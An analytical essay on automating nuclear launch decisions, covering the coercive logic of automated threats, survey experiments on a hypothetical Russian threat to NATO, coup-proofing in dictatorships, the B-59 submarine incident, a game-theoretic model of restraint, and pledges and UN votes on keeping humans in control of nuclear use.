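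An automated trigger meant to limit a conventional war is likely to misfire more often than a dead hand, which responds to nuclear explosions. Those are rare and hard to mistake for anything else, but a system meant to deter air strikes would have to distinguish an attack from the flights that take place near borders every day. An exercise, a lost pilot or a missile fired by a third country could look like an attack by the adversary.

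### What the threat costs the state that makes it

Suppose that each side would lose 100 units in a nuclear war, and that the target of the threat would gain 1 unit by crossing the line. Let p be the chance that crossing it leads to nuclear war, and assume for now that holding back carries no risk of war. If the target crosses, it gains 1 unit but loses 100 × p on average, so it should hold back if it thinks p is greater than 1%.

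A threshold of only 1% seems to favour the threatener, whether or not the threat is automated. A target that is 95% sure the machine is a bluff should still yield, because the remaining 5% is well above the threshold. But a target that already thinks there is a 5% chance that the leader would order a launch himself should yield for the same reason, so the leader doesn't need a machine.

The threatener also has to live with the machine's mistakes. If the trigger misfires with a probability of 0.1% a day, the chance of at least one misfire in 30 days is:

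1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 0.03

If war would mean a loss of 100, a 3% risk of war is an expected loss of 3. Even if the target is certain to yield, the threat is therefore worthwhile only for a state that values its own stake above 3, which is three times the target's stake.

In practice the target might still cross the line, perhaps because it misunderstands the threat. If it does so in 5% of cases, a fixed trigger adds an expected loss of about 5, bringing the total to about 8. A machine that launched in only 10% of those cases would reduce the extra loss to 0.5. It would still put p far above the target's 1% threshold, as long as the target believed in the machine. This is an argument for a random element in threats, which Schelling discussed in another chapter of his book, because chance can scale down a threat of certain war that is much bigger than it needs to be.

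Making the launch probabilistic doesn't reduce the number of misfires, and it makes the target's doubt about whether the machine is real more of a problem. If the target thinks there is a 5% chance that the machine is real, and a real machine would launch 10% of the time when the line is crossed, the target faces a 0.5% chance of a launch and should cross the line.

The risk of a misfire can put pressure on the target too, if yielding would persuade the threatener to switch the machine off. Ten days of exposure bring a risk of about 1%, which gives the target an expected loss equal to its whole stake. A target that expected the machine to stay on longer would do better to give in at once, while a threatener with a stake of 3 could hold out for about 30 days. The contest favours the side that cares more about the outcome, provided there is no misfire first. That may be why a weak state fighting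 for its survival would consider such a threat against a stronger state fighting a limited war.

### Three experiments with a Russian threat to NATO

No state has openly used an automated nuclear threat to coerce another, so the most direct evidence comes from surveys. Schwartz and Horowitz released a preprint on their survey experiments in May 2025, and the journal *International Organization* published a revised version in January 2026. They registered their predictions before collecting the data.

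Participants read about a hypothetical crisis set in 2030. The war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO. Putin announces that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

In one version of the threat, people remained in control of the launch. In the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically when its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version, the system was switched on.

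Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and the chance that it would use one by mistake even if NATO did not. They also said how strongly they would support or oppose crossing the line.

The wording in Study 1 explicitly specified whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Study 2 left this out because a real system might include an override, so it tested the theory with a weaker contrast. Study 3 used Study 2's milder wording with Members of Parliament. Because there were so few MPs, each one read both versions in random order.

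| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 members of the British public | About 1,060 members of the British public | 117 MPs |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change |
| Effect on willingness to cross the line | Down | Down, but not significantly | Down about 9 points |
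| Effect on the perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

In Study 1, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. Support for crossing it stayed fairly high, between 42% and 47%. The published article gives no figure for the rise in the perceived chance of nuclear use in Study 2. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports a rise of more than 13 points in a sample of over 1,000 people, which is probably that result.

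The MPs estimated similar risks for the two threats. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% with people in control and 39.1% with automation, and the chance of an accident at 26.3% and 28.2%. But they were less willing to cross the line when a machine would respond.

Schwartz and Horowitz had also predicted a backlash in which automation would make the public feel more threatened by Russia, more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Study 1 found no significant effect on any of these, possibly because an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, pushed opinion close to its limit.

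### What changed people's minds

The preprint compares the effect of making a nuclear threat explicit with the effect of automating it, a comparison that the published article moves to an appendix. Participants first read a warning in which Putin told NATO not to attack his forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicit nuclear threat under human control raised MPs' opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. Automating the threat added another 0.18. Making the threat explicit therefore had about twice the effect of automating it, without adding the risk that an automated system launches by mistake.

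In Study 1, public support for crossing the line fell from 54% after the vague warning to 45% after an explicit threat, whether or not it was automated. The explicit threats also caused a backlash, raising support for a significant increase in defence spending and lowering support for disarmament. A government that wanted to frighten NATO could therefore get much of the deterrent effect, and much of the backlash, without automating anything.

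The public's fear of accidents complicates the theory. The earlier calculation assumed that holding back was safe. If it is not, a target should compare the risks of crossing the line and holding back. In Study 1, automation raised the perceived risk of crossing by 12.3 points and of holding back by more than 13. The gap between the two did not grow, so automation gave participants no extra reason to hold back, yet opposition to crossing still rose. Participants may have assumed that Russia would switch the machine off if NATO gave in, or they may simply have been more frightened and not compared the two risks.

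Schwartz and Horowitz estimate that greater belief in the threat explained only a little over a quarter of the link between automation and opposition in Study 1. Such estimates depend on strong assumptions, but this one fits the result for MPs, who became less willing to fight without becoming more convinced that Russia would launch.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it, and may have backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. The first also assumes that MPs did more than calculate expected losses, because someone who only multiplies probabilities by losses would treat an uncertain estimate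 of 39% the same as a firm one.

The result for MPs may also be partly due to chance. In the published article, the nine-point difference has a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 2% of the time if automation had no effect. In the preprint, the same comparison on the full seven-point scale has a p-value of about 0.04, from a one-sided test that checked only for increased opposition. A test for a difference in either direction would give about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The one-sided test is defensible because Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted the direction, but the finding needs to be replicated with more politicians.

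### What a survey leaves out

The experiments measured how people's opinions changed after they read a few sentences, and the MPs who took part put no city at risk by their answers. In a real crisis, the Prime Minister and a few colleagues would decide, with secret intelligence and little sleep, while allies and generals pressed them to act. The changes in opinion might be smaller when leaders have days to consult experts, or larger when the danger is real.

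Public opinion could still matter in a crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz cite experiments in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it. If an automated threat frightened British voters, a government that wanted to defend Estonia might therefore find it harder to do so. But Study 2, which had a larger sample than Study 1, found no significant change in the public's willingness to fight.

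The scenario's choice of countries may also have affected the results in either direction. Britain has nuclear weapons and a treaty obligation to help Estonia, which should make its people harder to intimidate. But Russia once built a partly automated launch system and has accepted enormous losses in Ukraine, so its threats may sound more credible than another country's would. The results may not carry over to an Indian government facing a Pakistani threat or a South Korean government facing a North Korean one.

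The experiments' most important simplification was telling participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat. A real government would first have to find out whether the automated system existed.

### Proving that nobody can stop the machine

Automation is hard for an adversary to see because it consists largely of software. Horowitz and colleagues compare a state that automates its response but can't prove it to a driver in a game of chicken who has torn out his steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window. He can no longer steer, and he has gained nothing because the other driver still expects him to swerve. They conclude that such a state would have less flexibility and that the crisis would be less stable.

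The most obvious way for a state to prove that its threat is automated would be to show the opponent the program. Schwartz and Horowitz think states are very unlikely to share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Even with full access, the opponent would still need to know that the same code was running on the real system and that no general could override it by cutting the power or calling the missile crews.

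A test launch could show that a machine can fire a missile, but not that people would be unable to stop it in a war. Observers may also misread the test, as American intelligence misread the 1984 test of Perimeter.

Statements by leaders are easier to make and to fake. If automated threats work, a state has a reason to claim that it has an automated system without building one, because this would avoid any risk of a misfire. Opponents know this and should discount the claim. Schwartz and Horowitz say several things could make the claim more believable, including private messages to the target, intercepted communications, a record of honest threats, and a situation desperate enough for a leader to gamble. They also think recent progress in AI has made it easy to believe that a state has the technology for such a system.

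An override makes the problem worse because it protects the threatener from accidents but can also make the threat unbelievable. If operators could catch nine out of ten misfires, the risk over 30 days would fall from 3% to 0.3%, and the threatener's expected loss from 3 to 0.3. But if the target thought there was a 99.5% chance that the leader would use the same override after a real attack, the remaining 0.5% risk would be below the target's 1% threshold, and it would cross the line. A government that kept an override would therefore have good reason to hide it.

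On the numbers above, an automated threat could work even if the target sees only a small chance that the machine is real. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise argue that a reasonable suspicion might make a government consider backing down. This is the best reply to the problem of proving that the machine is real. But a state that is bluffing would benefit as much as one that has automated its weapons, so this is a weak reason to build the machine.

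### Why leaders would want to keep their options

Political leaders rarely like to give up control of important decisions, especially in a crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers agreed that if a missile site in Cuba shot down an American spy plane, the Air Force would attack the site. Four days later a Soviet crew shot one down and killed the pilot, apparently without Moscow's permission. Kennedy decided to wait, and the two governments reached a settlement the next day. An automated system set up to carry out the earlier decision would have attacked the site even though Kennedy no longer wanted to.

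A conventionally weaker state might need this flexibility even more. If a stray missile hit the wrong target and the stronger side apologised, the weaker side would want to accept the apology. It might also want to offer a ceasefire, surrender a town or change its demands. A machine with a fixed trigger would not allow for any of this unless someone could reprogram it quickly, in which case the commitment would not be irrevocable.

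The target could also respond by spending more on its forces, although this would take years and so might not worry a leader who expected to lose the war within weeks. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that countries announce that they would impose sanctions on anyone who built such a system, and that NATO use wargames to practise its responses. The preprint adds that leaders could declare that they will not give in to nuclear threats. In November 2024, a few weeks after the survey of MPs, Prime Minister Keir Starmer made a similar statement about Russia's nuclear rhetoric and British support for Ukraine.

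A state can answer an automated threat by declaring that it will never yield, but that declaration is also a commitment that makes it harder to back down. If Moscow has automated its response and London has promised never to yield, each is relying on the other to back down. Commitment helps the side that commits first and makes its commitment known, but in a fast crisis two governments may both commit before either has heard from the other.

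The most dangerous response to an automated threat would be to attack the system behind it. A target that had decided to fight would have a strong motive to disable the system before crossing the line that would trigger it. In the wargame by Schneider and colleagues, most teams with a cyber weapon did much the same. If the threatening state expected such an attack, it might program the system to treat a lost connection as an attack, and then an ordinary network failure could start a war.

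### Whether nuclear threats coerce anyone

All of this assumes that nuclear threats can do more than deter attacks, and political scientists disagree about whether they can. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2017) used statistics and case studies to argue that nuclear weapons are useful for little more than self-defence. In their view, nuclear blackmail fails because nobody believes a state would launch a nuclear attack for political gain. One of their cases is the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. India fought back, and Pakistan had to withdraw.

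Matthew Kroenig (2018) argues that having more or better nuclear weapons than its opponent can give a state bargaining power, because it would suffer less in a nuclear war and so can take greater risks in a crisis. Other researchers, including David Logan and Kyungwon Suh, have questioned the evidence for this.

Part of the dispute comes from how researchers classify crises. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a collection of book reviews, Beardsley asks whether some findings depend on arbitrary choices, such as which state counts as the challenger. His example is the Cuban missile crisis. If the United States was the challenger, because it demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles, the crisis looks like successful coercion by the side with the larger arsenal. If the Soviet Union was the challenger, because it had put the missiles in Cuba, the United States was defending the existing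 situation, and the crisis supports a different theory.

Neither theory is very encouraging for a weak state. In Kroenig's, the state with the stronger arsenal has the advantage. If a small nuclear power could do only half as much damage to its opponent, reducing the opponent's loss in a war from 100 to 50, the risk of war at which the opponent would yield would rise from 1% to 2%. Automation could not remove that disadvantage, but the opponent's belief that the machine would almost certainly launch could outweigh it.

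Sechser and Fuhrmann's theory allows a larger role for automation than their conclusion suggests. If nuclear threats fail mainly because nobody believes them, an automated threat that was believed might succeed where Pakistan's failed. Their cases cannot test this, since none of them involved an automated threat. Threats can also fail for reasons that automation would not change, since the target may care too much about the territory or find it humiliating to give in publicly. Partly for this reason, researchers generally think it is harder to make a state undo something than to deter it from acting.

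The war in Ukraine is the closest recent comparison, though it involved no publicly known automated threat. Russia's nuclear threats did not stop Western countries from arming Ukraine, but they may have helped to keep NATO from intervening more directly. At one point, American intelligence agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. Although Putin kept control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, his threats worried the Biden administration enough that it set up task forces and simulated a crisis in which Moscow demanded an end to all military support for Ukraine.

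## Fear of disobedience and coups at home

A government may want automation because it does not trust its own officers. They might refuse to launch, launch without permission, or use their control of the weapons to overthrow the government. Dictators have the most reason to worry, but democracies have had such fears too. In April 1961 French generals seized power in Algiers while scientists were preparing a nuclear test in the Sahara, and the test went ahead during the revolt. The Strategic Studies Institute's *Nuclear Weapons* has a chapter on whether this was a "nuclear coup".

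### Assertive and delegative control

The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguished two ways of organising nuclear command. Under assertive control, political leaders keep control of the means of launching for as long as possible, for example by storing warheads apart from missiles or locking them with codes. Under delegative control, lower-ranking officers hold working weapons and can fire them without help from the capital. An attack that kills the leaders can paralyse an assertive system, whereas a delegative system could still retaliate, but more people could launch by mistake or on their own initiative.

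Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, points out that every state has to delegate eventually, because somebody outside the capital must fire the weapon. States differ in when they do it. Narang uses "delegate" to mean giving someone the ability to launch, whether or not the rules allow them to use it. If a submarine crew has everything it needs to fire its missiles, the state has delegated, even if the crew has orders to wait.

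| When officers gain the ability to launch | Examples | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| In peacetime | United States in the Cold War, Britain, probably France | Complacency, and a small chance of unauthorised use that adds up over the years |
| Early in a crisis | Pakistan, North Korea, possibly India | Units with little practice suddenly control nuclear weapons under great stress |
| In the middle of a war | Israel in the 1970s, South Africa in the 1980s | Acting too late to bring in outside help, which was the purpose of these arsenals |
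| Late in a war | China | Losing the command system before anyone can release the weapons |

Outsiders infer much of this from each state's strategy, as Narang admits, because governments guard the details closely.

A government that fears decapitation has reason to delegate launch authority early, but it may want to wait if it distrusts its officers. Automation seems to resolve this conflict, because the ruler could keep the decision to himself and the weapons would still respond if the officers in between were dead, cut off or disloyal.

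### Why dictators might automate more

If a launch order had to pass through five people in turn, each with a 95% chance of obeying, it would get through only 77% of the time. Replacing three of them with machines would raise that to 90%. Two-person rules, which War on the Rocks describes as a common answer to the always/never dilemma, also let either person block a launch.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* starts its argument about dictators with conventional war. Dictators distrust their people and often their armed forces. They therefore "coup-proof" the military by arranging it so that it cannot easily overthrow them, for instance by promoting officers for loyalty rather than skill. A fighter squadron needs pilots, who could turn their weapons on the regime. If a few loyalists could run a large force of robotic aircraft from one command post, the dictator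 would depend on fewer people.

Horowitz applies this to nuclear weapons. Officers who secretly oppose the regime might refuse an order that software would carry out, and having fewer people between the ruler and the missiles gives the ruler tighter control. Dictators might therefore accept more dangerous uses of AI in their nuclear forces than democracies would. The United States, Britain and Israel, by contrast, regularly describe their trained, professional soldiers as the key to their success. Horowitz and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted agents could keep control.

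Disobedience threatens a large arsenal less than the five-person example suggests. If 100 missile crews decide independently and each has a 5% chance of refusing, about 95 will still launch. A ruler has more to fear from a refusal at a point every order must pass through, or from a whole service turning against him. Both dangers are greater for a small arsenal with a single line of command.

### Why they might not

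Horowitz acknowledges that dictators may at first be sceptical of AI, because they want to centralise the use of force and are reluctant to delegate power to machines. He expects their distrust of people to outweigh this eventually. That seems likely for machines that carry out the ruler's orders, which strengthen his control, but doubtful for machines that decide when to launch, which take that decision away from him. While he is alive, distrust of his officers gives him a reason to build the first kind but not the second. The second kind might still appeal to him as a dead hand, to retaliate after his death, when his officers would no longer fear him.

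Even with automation, a ruler still has to trust people. He would depend less on missile crews and more on the engineers who write and maintain the software. A few engineers are easier to watch than a missile force, and they command no troops. But an officer's refusal is obvious at once, whereas an engineer could hide a flaw in the code years before anyone gave an order. A ruler who cannot read code would need other engineers to look for such flaws.

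An automated system would also carry out orders from anyone with the right codes. In August 1991, Soviet officials, including the defence minister, cut Mikhail Gorbachev's communications at his holiday home in Crimea and tried to take power. If a computer in the defence ministry had been able to launch every missile, the plotters would not have needed any missile crew to cooperate. Automation can therefore protect a ruler against disobedient crews, but it also gives rebels much more reason to seize the command post.

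Many dictators protect themselves by keeping several armed organisations that watch one another, such as an army, a palace guard and a secret police force. Horowitz notes that centralised AI would undermine this practice. Whichever organisation ran the system would control the whole arsenal. The ruler could require codes from two rival organisations, but then either could block a launch, which is the problem the ruler wanted to solve. Horowitz thinks Leninist regimes such as China would be even more prone to centralise, because they tend not to rely on rival forces.

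### What distrustful governments have done

Governments that feared their own people have often added human checks instead of removing them. According to Narang, South Africa's white-minority government kept its six bombs disassembled, and assembling one required political, military and scientific representatives. France, however, apparently let its armed forces hold short-range nuclear weapons in peacetime during the Cold War, despite the generals' revolt.

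According to Western accounts, KGB troops in the early Cold War guarded Soviet warheads apart from the units that would fire them, but few Soviet documents about this are public. The Communist Party also placed political officers throughout the armed forces to watch the commanders. *Don’t turn around, der Kommissar’s in town*, a statistical study of dictatorships from 1950 to 2010, found strong evidence that such officers help prevent coups, though they are not especially good at stopping one that has begun.

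Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system, fits Horowitz's argument better because it could bypass both the normal chain of command and the missile crews. A leadership that distrusted its generals might well have wanted such a system. But the men who worked on it spoke of concerns about decapitation and hasty launches, not disloyal crews, and Soviet leaders rejected the fully automatic version.

China has kept tight political control of its nuclear weapons through methods that slow their use. It has long stored most warheads separately from its missiles, and Narang reports that each step towards readiness apparently needs approval from the chairman of the Central Military Commission, the body through which the party commands the armed forces. Units reportedly practise assembling and releasing the weapons as if China had already suffered a nuclear attack. Submarines will make this control harder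 to maintain, since they probably leave port with warheads already on their missiles. That could give Beijing a new reason to want electronic locks, which would let leaders keep control without automating a launch.

In Pakistan, civilian leaders have the most reason to fear a coup. The army took power in October 1999, 17 months after the country's first nuclear tests. The Carnegie Endowment (1999) remarked on the military's uniform support for the coup; a divided army might have fought over the arsenal. The prime minister now formally heads the National Command Authority, which is responsible for nuclear policy, but the military runs the arsenal in practice. A civilian leader might want an automated system that bypassed the generals, but would need them to build it.

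Pakistan's army worries about extremists and disloyal insiders, and keeping its nuclear weapons in pieces during peacetime helps guard against them. Narang expects this practice to change quickly if India mobilises, because Pakistan needs usable short-range missiles near the front. If officers there lost contact with their superiors, each brigadier with a missile battery might have to decide for himself whether the country's survival was at stake. Nobody outside Pakistan knows how many of the locks on these weapons would still prevent unauthorised use by then.

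North Korea is the country most likely to fit Horowitz's argument. A published picture of a red button on Kim Jong Un's desk signals that he alone controls the weapons. Yet his communications may fail early in a war. Narang mentions rumours that the country once relied on its mobile phone network for nuclear command. He thinks Kim could rationally let his officers launch on their own early in a crisis, or set up a dead hand. A ruler afraid of a coup would dislike giving officers that power, so both this fear and his weak communications should make a dead hand attractive to Kim. But no public evidence, including his 2022 law on "automatic" retaliation, shows that he has chosen one.

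Even if Kim did build a dead hand, outsiders could not easily tell whether he feared his generals or an American attack. The same is true of the other cases, and nine nuclear-armed states are too few to separate the two motives statistically. The public record suggests that distrust of officers leads governments to divide custody and add locks more often than to automate launches. But most of that record predates AI that could replace much of what officers do, so it is weak evidence about what a dictator would choose now.

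### Arkhipov and the submarine B-59

Refusal is a safeguard when a launch order is a mistake, though a ruler sees it as a fault. Suppose a mistaken launch does 100 units of harm and failing to carry out a justified order does 50. If officers cannot tell mistaken orders from justified ones, and so refuse both equally often, their refusals do more good than harm only if over a third of launch orders would be mistaken. If they would refuse half of the mistaken orders but only a tenth of the justified ones, that threshold falls to about 9%. This calculation leaves out deterrence, which would weaken if an enemy expected refusals.

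The most famous refusal took place during the Cuban missile crisis. Four Soviet submarines had sailed for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October 1962 American ships surrounded one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The crew was exhausted, the air was hot and foul, and the submarine had been out of contact for two days. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, talked him out of it.

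Other survivors place the most dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced. Peace News, drawing on the historian Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, recounts that an American aircraft flew past with a searchlight, fired tracer bullets close to the submarine and dropped blinding flares. Savitsky believed he was under attack and headed below to prepare the torpedo. A signals officer carrying a searchlight got stuck in the tower behind him. Arkhipov, still at the top, saw an American destroyer flashing an apology and called off the preparations. Ryurik Ketov, another submarine commander, told the National Security Archive that the signals officer was blocking Savitsky's way down and that the order never reached the torpedo officer.

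Arkhipov never confirmed his role. In his only known public account, a talk in 1997, he described the aircraft and the captain's shock, and said that a captain in that position could have dived and assumed he was at war, but he did not mention stopping anyone. He was also angry that a journalist had revealed the story, so he had a motive to play it down. According to the National Security Archive, none of the men who reported Savitsky's order witnessed the exchange on the tower. The official Soviet debriefings were still secret when National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) appeared. The witnesses agree fairly well that Savitsky wanted the torpedo ready, but it is much less certain how close he came to firing it and how much Arkhipov did to stop him.

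It is also unclear whose consent Savitsky needed. National Geographic gives the usual version, in which three senior officers on each submarine had to agree. The Past's *Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that the other submarines required only two, so B-59 may have had an extra check only because Arkhipov was on board. In the usual version, one of the other two officers supported Savitsky. Peace News identifies the third officer as Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer, so the vote to fire would have come from the officer the party had put there to ensure loyalty.

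If the rules did require Arkhipov's consent, he was not disobeying anyone when he withheld it, because no order had come from Moscow. The danger arose because Moscow had given the ability to fire a nuclear torpedo to a captain it could not reach. An electronic lock that needed a code from Moscow would have stopped Savitsky even without Arkhipov, but it would also have made the torpedo useless if the submarine lost contact in a real war. Officers who use their own judgement also do not always hold back. Two Soviet generals, acting on their own, ordered the shooting down of the American spy plane over Cuba that day.

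Arkhipov, like Petrov in 1983, had information that contradicted the alarm. A missile silo crew usually has only a coded message and can check little except whether it is genuine. Replacing that crew with a machine would therefore be a smaller loss of informed judgement than replacing the officers who assess warnings, but it would also remove people who might refuse a plainly reckless order. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* stresses that one person can order a nuclear attack in the United States. That means officers further down may be the last check on a president who has lost his judgement. A dictator has a stronger motive to remove that check, because it restrains him.

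## Rivals' choices and promises of human control

A government that trusts its own officers may still automate because of what it thinks its rivals are doing. The European Leadership Network (2025) lists fear of falling behind adversaries as one reason the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain are considering AI for their nuclear operations. None of them can see much of what the others have built, so each has to guess. Shanahan warns that the mere perception that a state is adding AI to nuclear command, or is thinking of reducing human oversight, could be destabilising. Since 2022, several governments have tried to influence their rivals' guesses by promising to keep people in control.

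### Pressure from faster conventional war

A nuclear decision would probably come during a conventional war, and AI is making conventional war faster. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, described the aim as operating at "machine speed", so that a military can act before its opponent has worked out a response. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that a government that fears losing before it can make a considered nuclear decision may turn to launch on warning, pre-delegation or automation. Faster missiles create similar pressure, but Horowitz thinks AI differs because hurried people can also leave their judgement to the software.

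AI shortens the time a government has to decide what to do as its conventional forces lose, but it does not shorten a ballistic missile's flight time. If planners once expected ten days between the first air strikes and the loss of their main command posts, and now expect one, launching on warning of nuclear missiles would not help them, because the strikes that worry them are conventional. Russia's 2024 doctrine partly addresses this problem, because its grounds for nuclear use are not limited to ballistic missiles. Most governments in this position would gain more from dispersing their weapons early or pre-delegating launch authority to officers than from automating launch, unless they distrust those officers.

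Horowitz also gives the counter-argument that nuclear war plans already assume haste and conventional defeat. Pakistan, for example, has short-range missiles because its generals expect a rapid Indian advance. This is a good reply to the claim that speed is a new problem, but a weaker one if AI makes war much faster, because a plan that allows a day for consulting allies does not work in two hours. Nobody knows how much AI would speed up a war between two nuclear-armed states, and the best-documented AI-aided campaign, against Iran in 2026, had nuclear-armed states on only one side.

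### A game of restraint

A rival's automation could be a reason to copy it or a reason to be careful. A two-by-two game makes it easier to see which. Two states, A and B, each choose between restraint, which keeps people in charge of the launch decision, and automation. The game measures expected losses, and all the numbers are invented:

- An automated system may start a war by accident. This costs both states 3, whichever of them owns the system.
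- A state that automates alone gains 1 from being faster than its rival.
- A state that is restrained while its rival automates loses another 6, because it is slower and easier to disarm.
- If both automate, each loses an extra 1, because the two systems may react to each other.

| | B is restrained | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A is restrained | A loses 0, B loses 0 | A loses 9, B loses 2 |
| A automates | A loses 2, B loses 9 | A loses 7, B loses 7 |

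If B shows restraint, A loses 0 by showing restraint too and 2 by automating. If B automates, A loses 7 by automating too and 9 by showing restraint. Mutual restraint and mutual automation are therefore both stable, although the two states prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt.

Let q be the chance, in A's opinion, that B is restrained. A's expected loss is 9 × (1 − q) if it is restrained and 2q + 7 × (1 − q) if it automates. Restraint has the lower expected loss only if:

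q > 50%

A more vulnerable state needs to be surer that its rival will show restraint. If it would lose 12 instead of 6 by being the only restrained state, it should show restraint only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will too. One such state can end restraint on both sides. Suppose it is only 70% sure, so it automates. Its rival needed to be only 50% sure to show restraint, but it automates as well when it finds out.

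A state with a secure second strike loses much less by being slower. If that loss is 2, the state does better by showing restraint, whatever its rival does. A rival's automation is then a reason for caution, because a second automated system would have its own accidents and might react to the first. This fits Horowitz's suggestion that the dangers of AI could make some governments more careful about where they use it.

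Restraint fails completely if the gain from automating alone exceeds the loss from accidents. With a gain of 4 instead of 1, each state automates regardless of what it expects the other to do, and each loses 7, when both could have lost nothing by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so only enforcement would help, not reassurance.

Launch decisions seem closer to an assurance game than to the prisoner's dilemma that people often assume when they talk about an AI arms race. It is hard to see what most states would gain from being the only one to risk a mistaken launch by automating the decision. The temptation to race is stronger in warning and analysis, where faster software may bring a real advantage and its errors are harder to notice.

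Even in an assurance game, where each state wants to be restrained if the other is, a state that secretly plans to automate has as much reason to promise restraint as one that doesn't. If A plans to automate, it still prefers B to be restrained, because A then loses 2 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out this general problem with promises in 1990.

A promise may still be weak evidence of restraint. Suppose A thinks there is a 45% chance that B is restrained. A restrained B would certainly promise restraint, and a B that had secretly automated would do so four times out of five. After hearing the promise, A should raise its estimate to about 51%. That is just enough if A needs to be 50% sure that B is restrained, but far too low if it needs to be 80% sure.

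### From the 2022 review to the Biden–Xi sentence

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel set up by Congress, recommended that key states affirm a policy that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*). Chris McGuire, who worked at the White House that year, told ChinaTalk that he proposed a similar statement and that Pentagon officials found it weird because they could not see why anyone would use AI for such a decision. He thinks the statement got into the Nuclear Posture Review, the main statement of American nuclear policy, almost because the Pentagon had "bigger fish to fry".

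In the public version of the review, released in October 2022, the United States promises to keep a person in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

France, Britain and the United States had made a similar promise that July, in a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They said they would maintain "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing "sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. They described this as long-standing policy. Shanahan points out that they did not mention AI.

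The State Department later put almost the same sentence in its first draft of a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, but according to Shanahan the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. Sixty countries have endorsed the declaration.

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, according to TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia that AI will never control*. After Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House said the two leaders had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the Chinese summary made the same point. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, calls it a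 win to get "the same sentence on two readouts" but would not call it an agreement. The sentence is narrower than the 2022 promises because it covers the decision but not the actions that inform it.

Congress has done less. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to deny federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass during that Congress. The defence act for 2025 contains a milder statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a President's nuclear decisions. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two broader bills to protect human judgement and skills as the military adopts AI (Frudd 2026, in *Bessent*). Neither had passed by late November.

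### The votes at the United Nations

In 2025 Mexico proposed the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. The resolution demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems as a whole and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

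The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to United Nations press coverage, the nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour, as RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* (2026) notes.

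France, Britain and the United States voted against Mexico's text even though it mentions their commitments to human control. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), which covers the three allies' votes on that year's nuclear resolutions, opens with their commitment to the NPT. They may have objected to the scope of Mexico's text. A demand for human control over the whole command system could apply to software that discards radar signals without human supervision, which the United States has used for decades. The text also calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and asks states to report on their policies to international forums. All three governments could support human control of launches and still object to each of these points.

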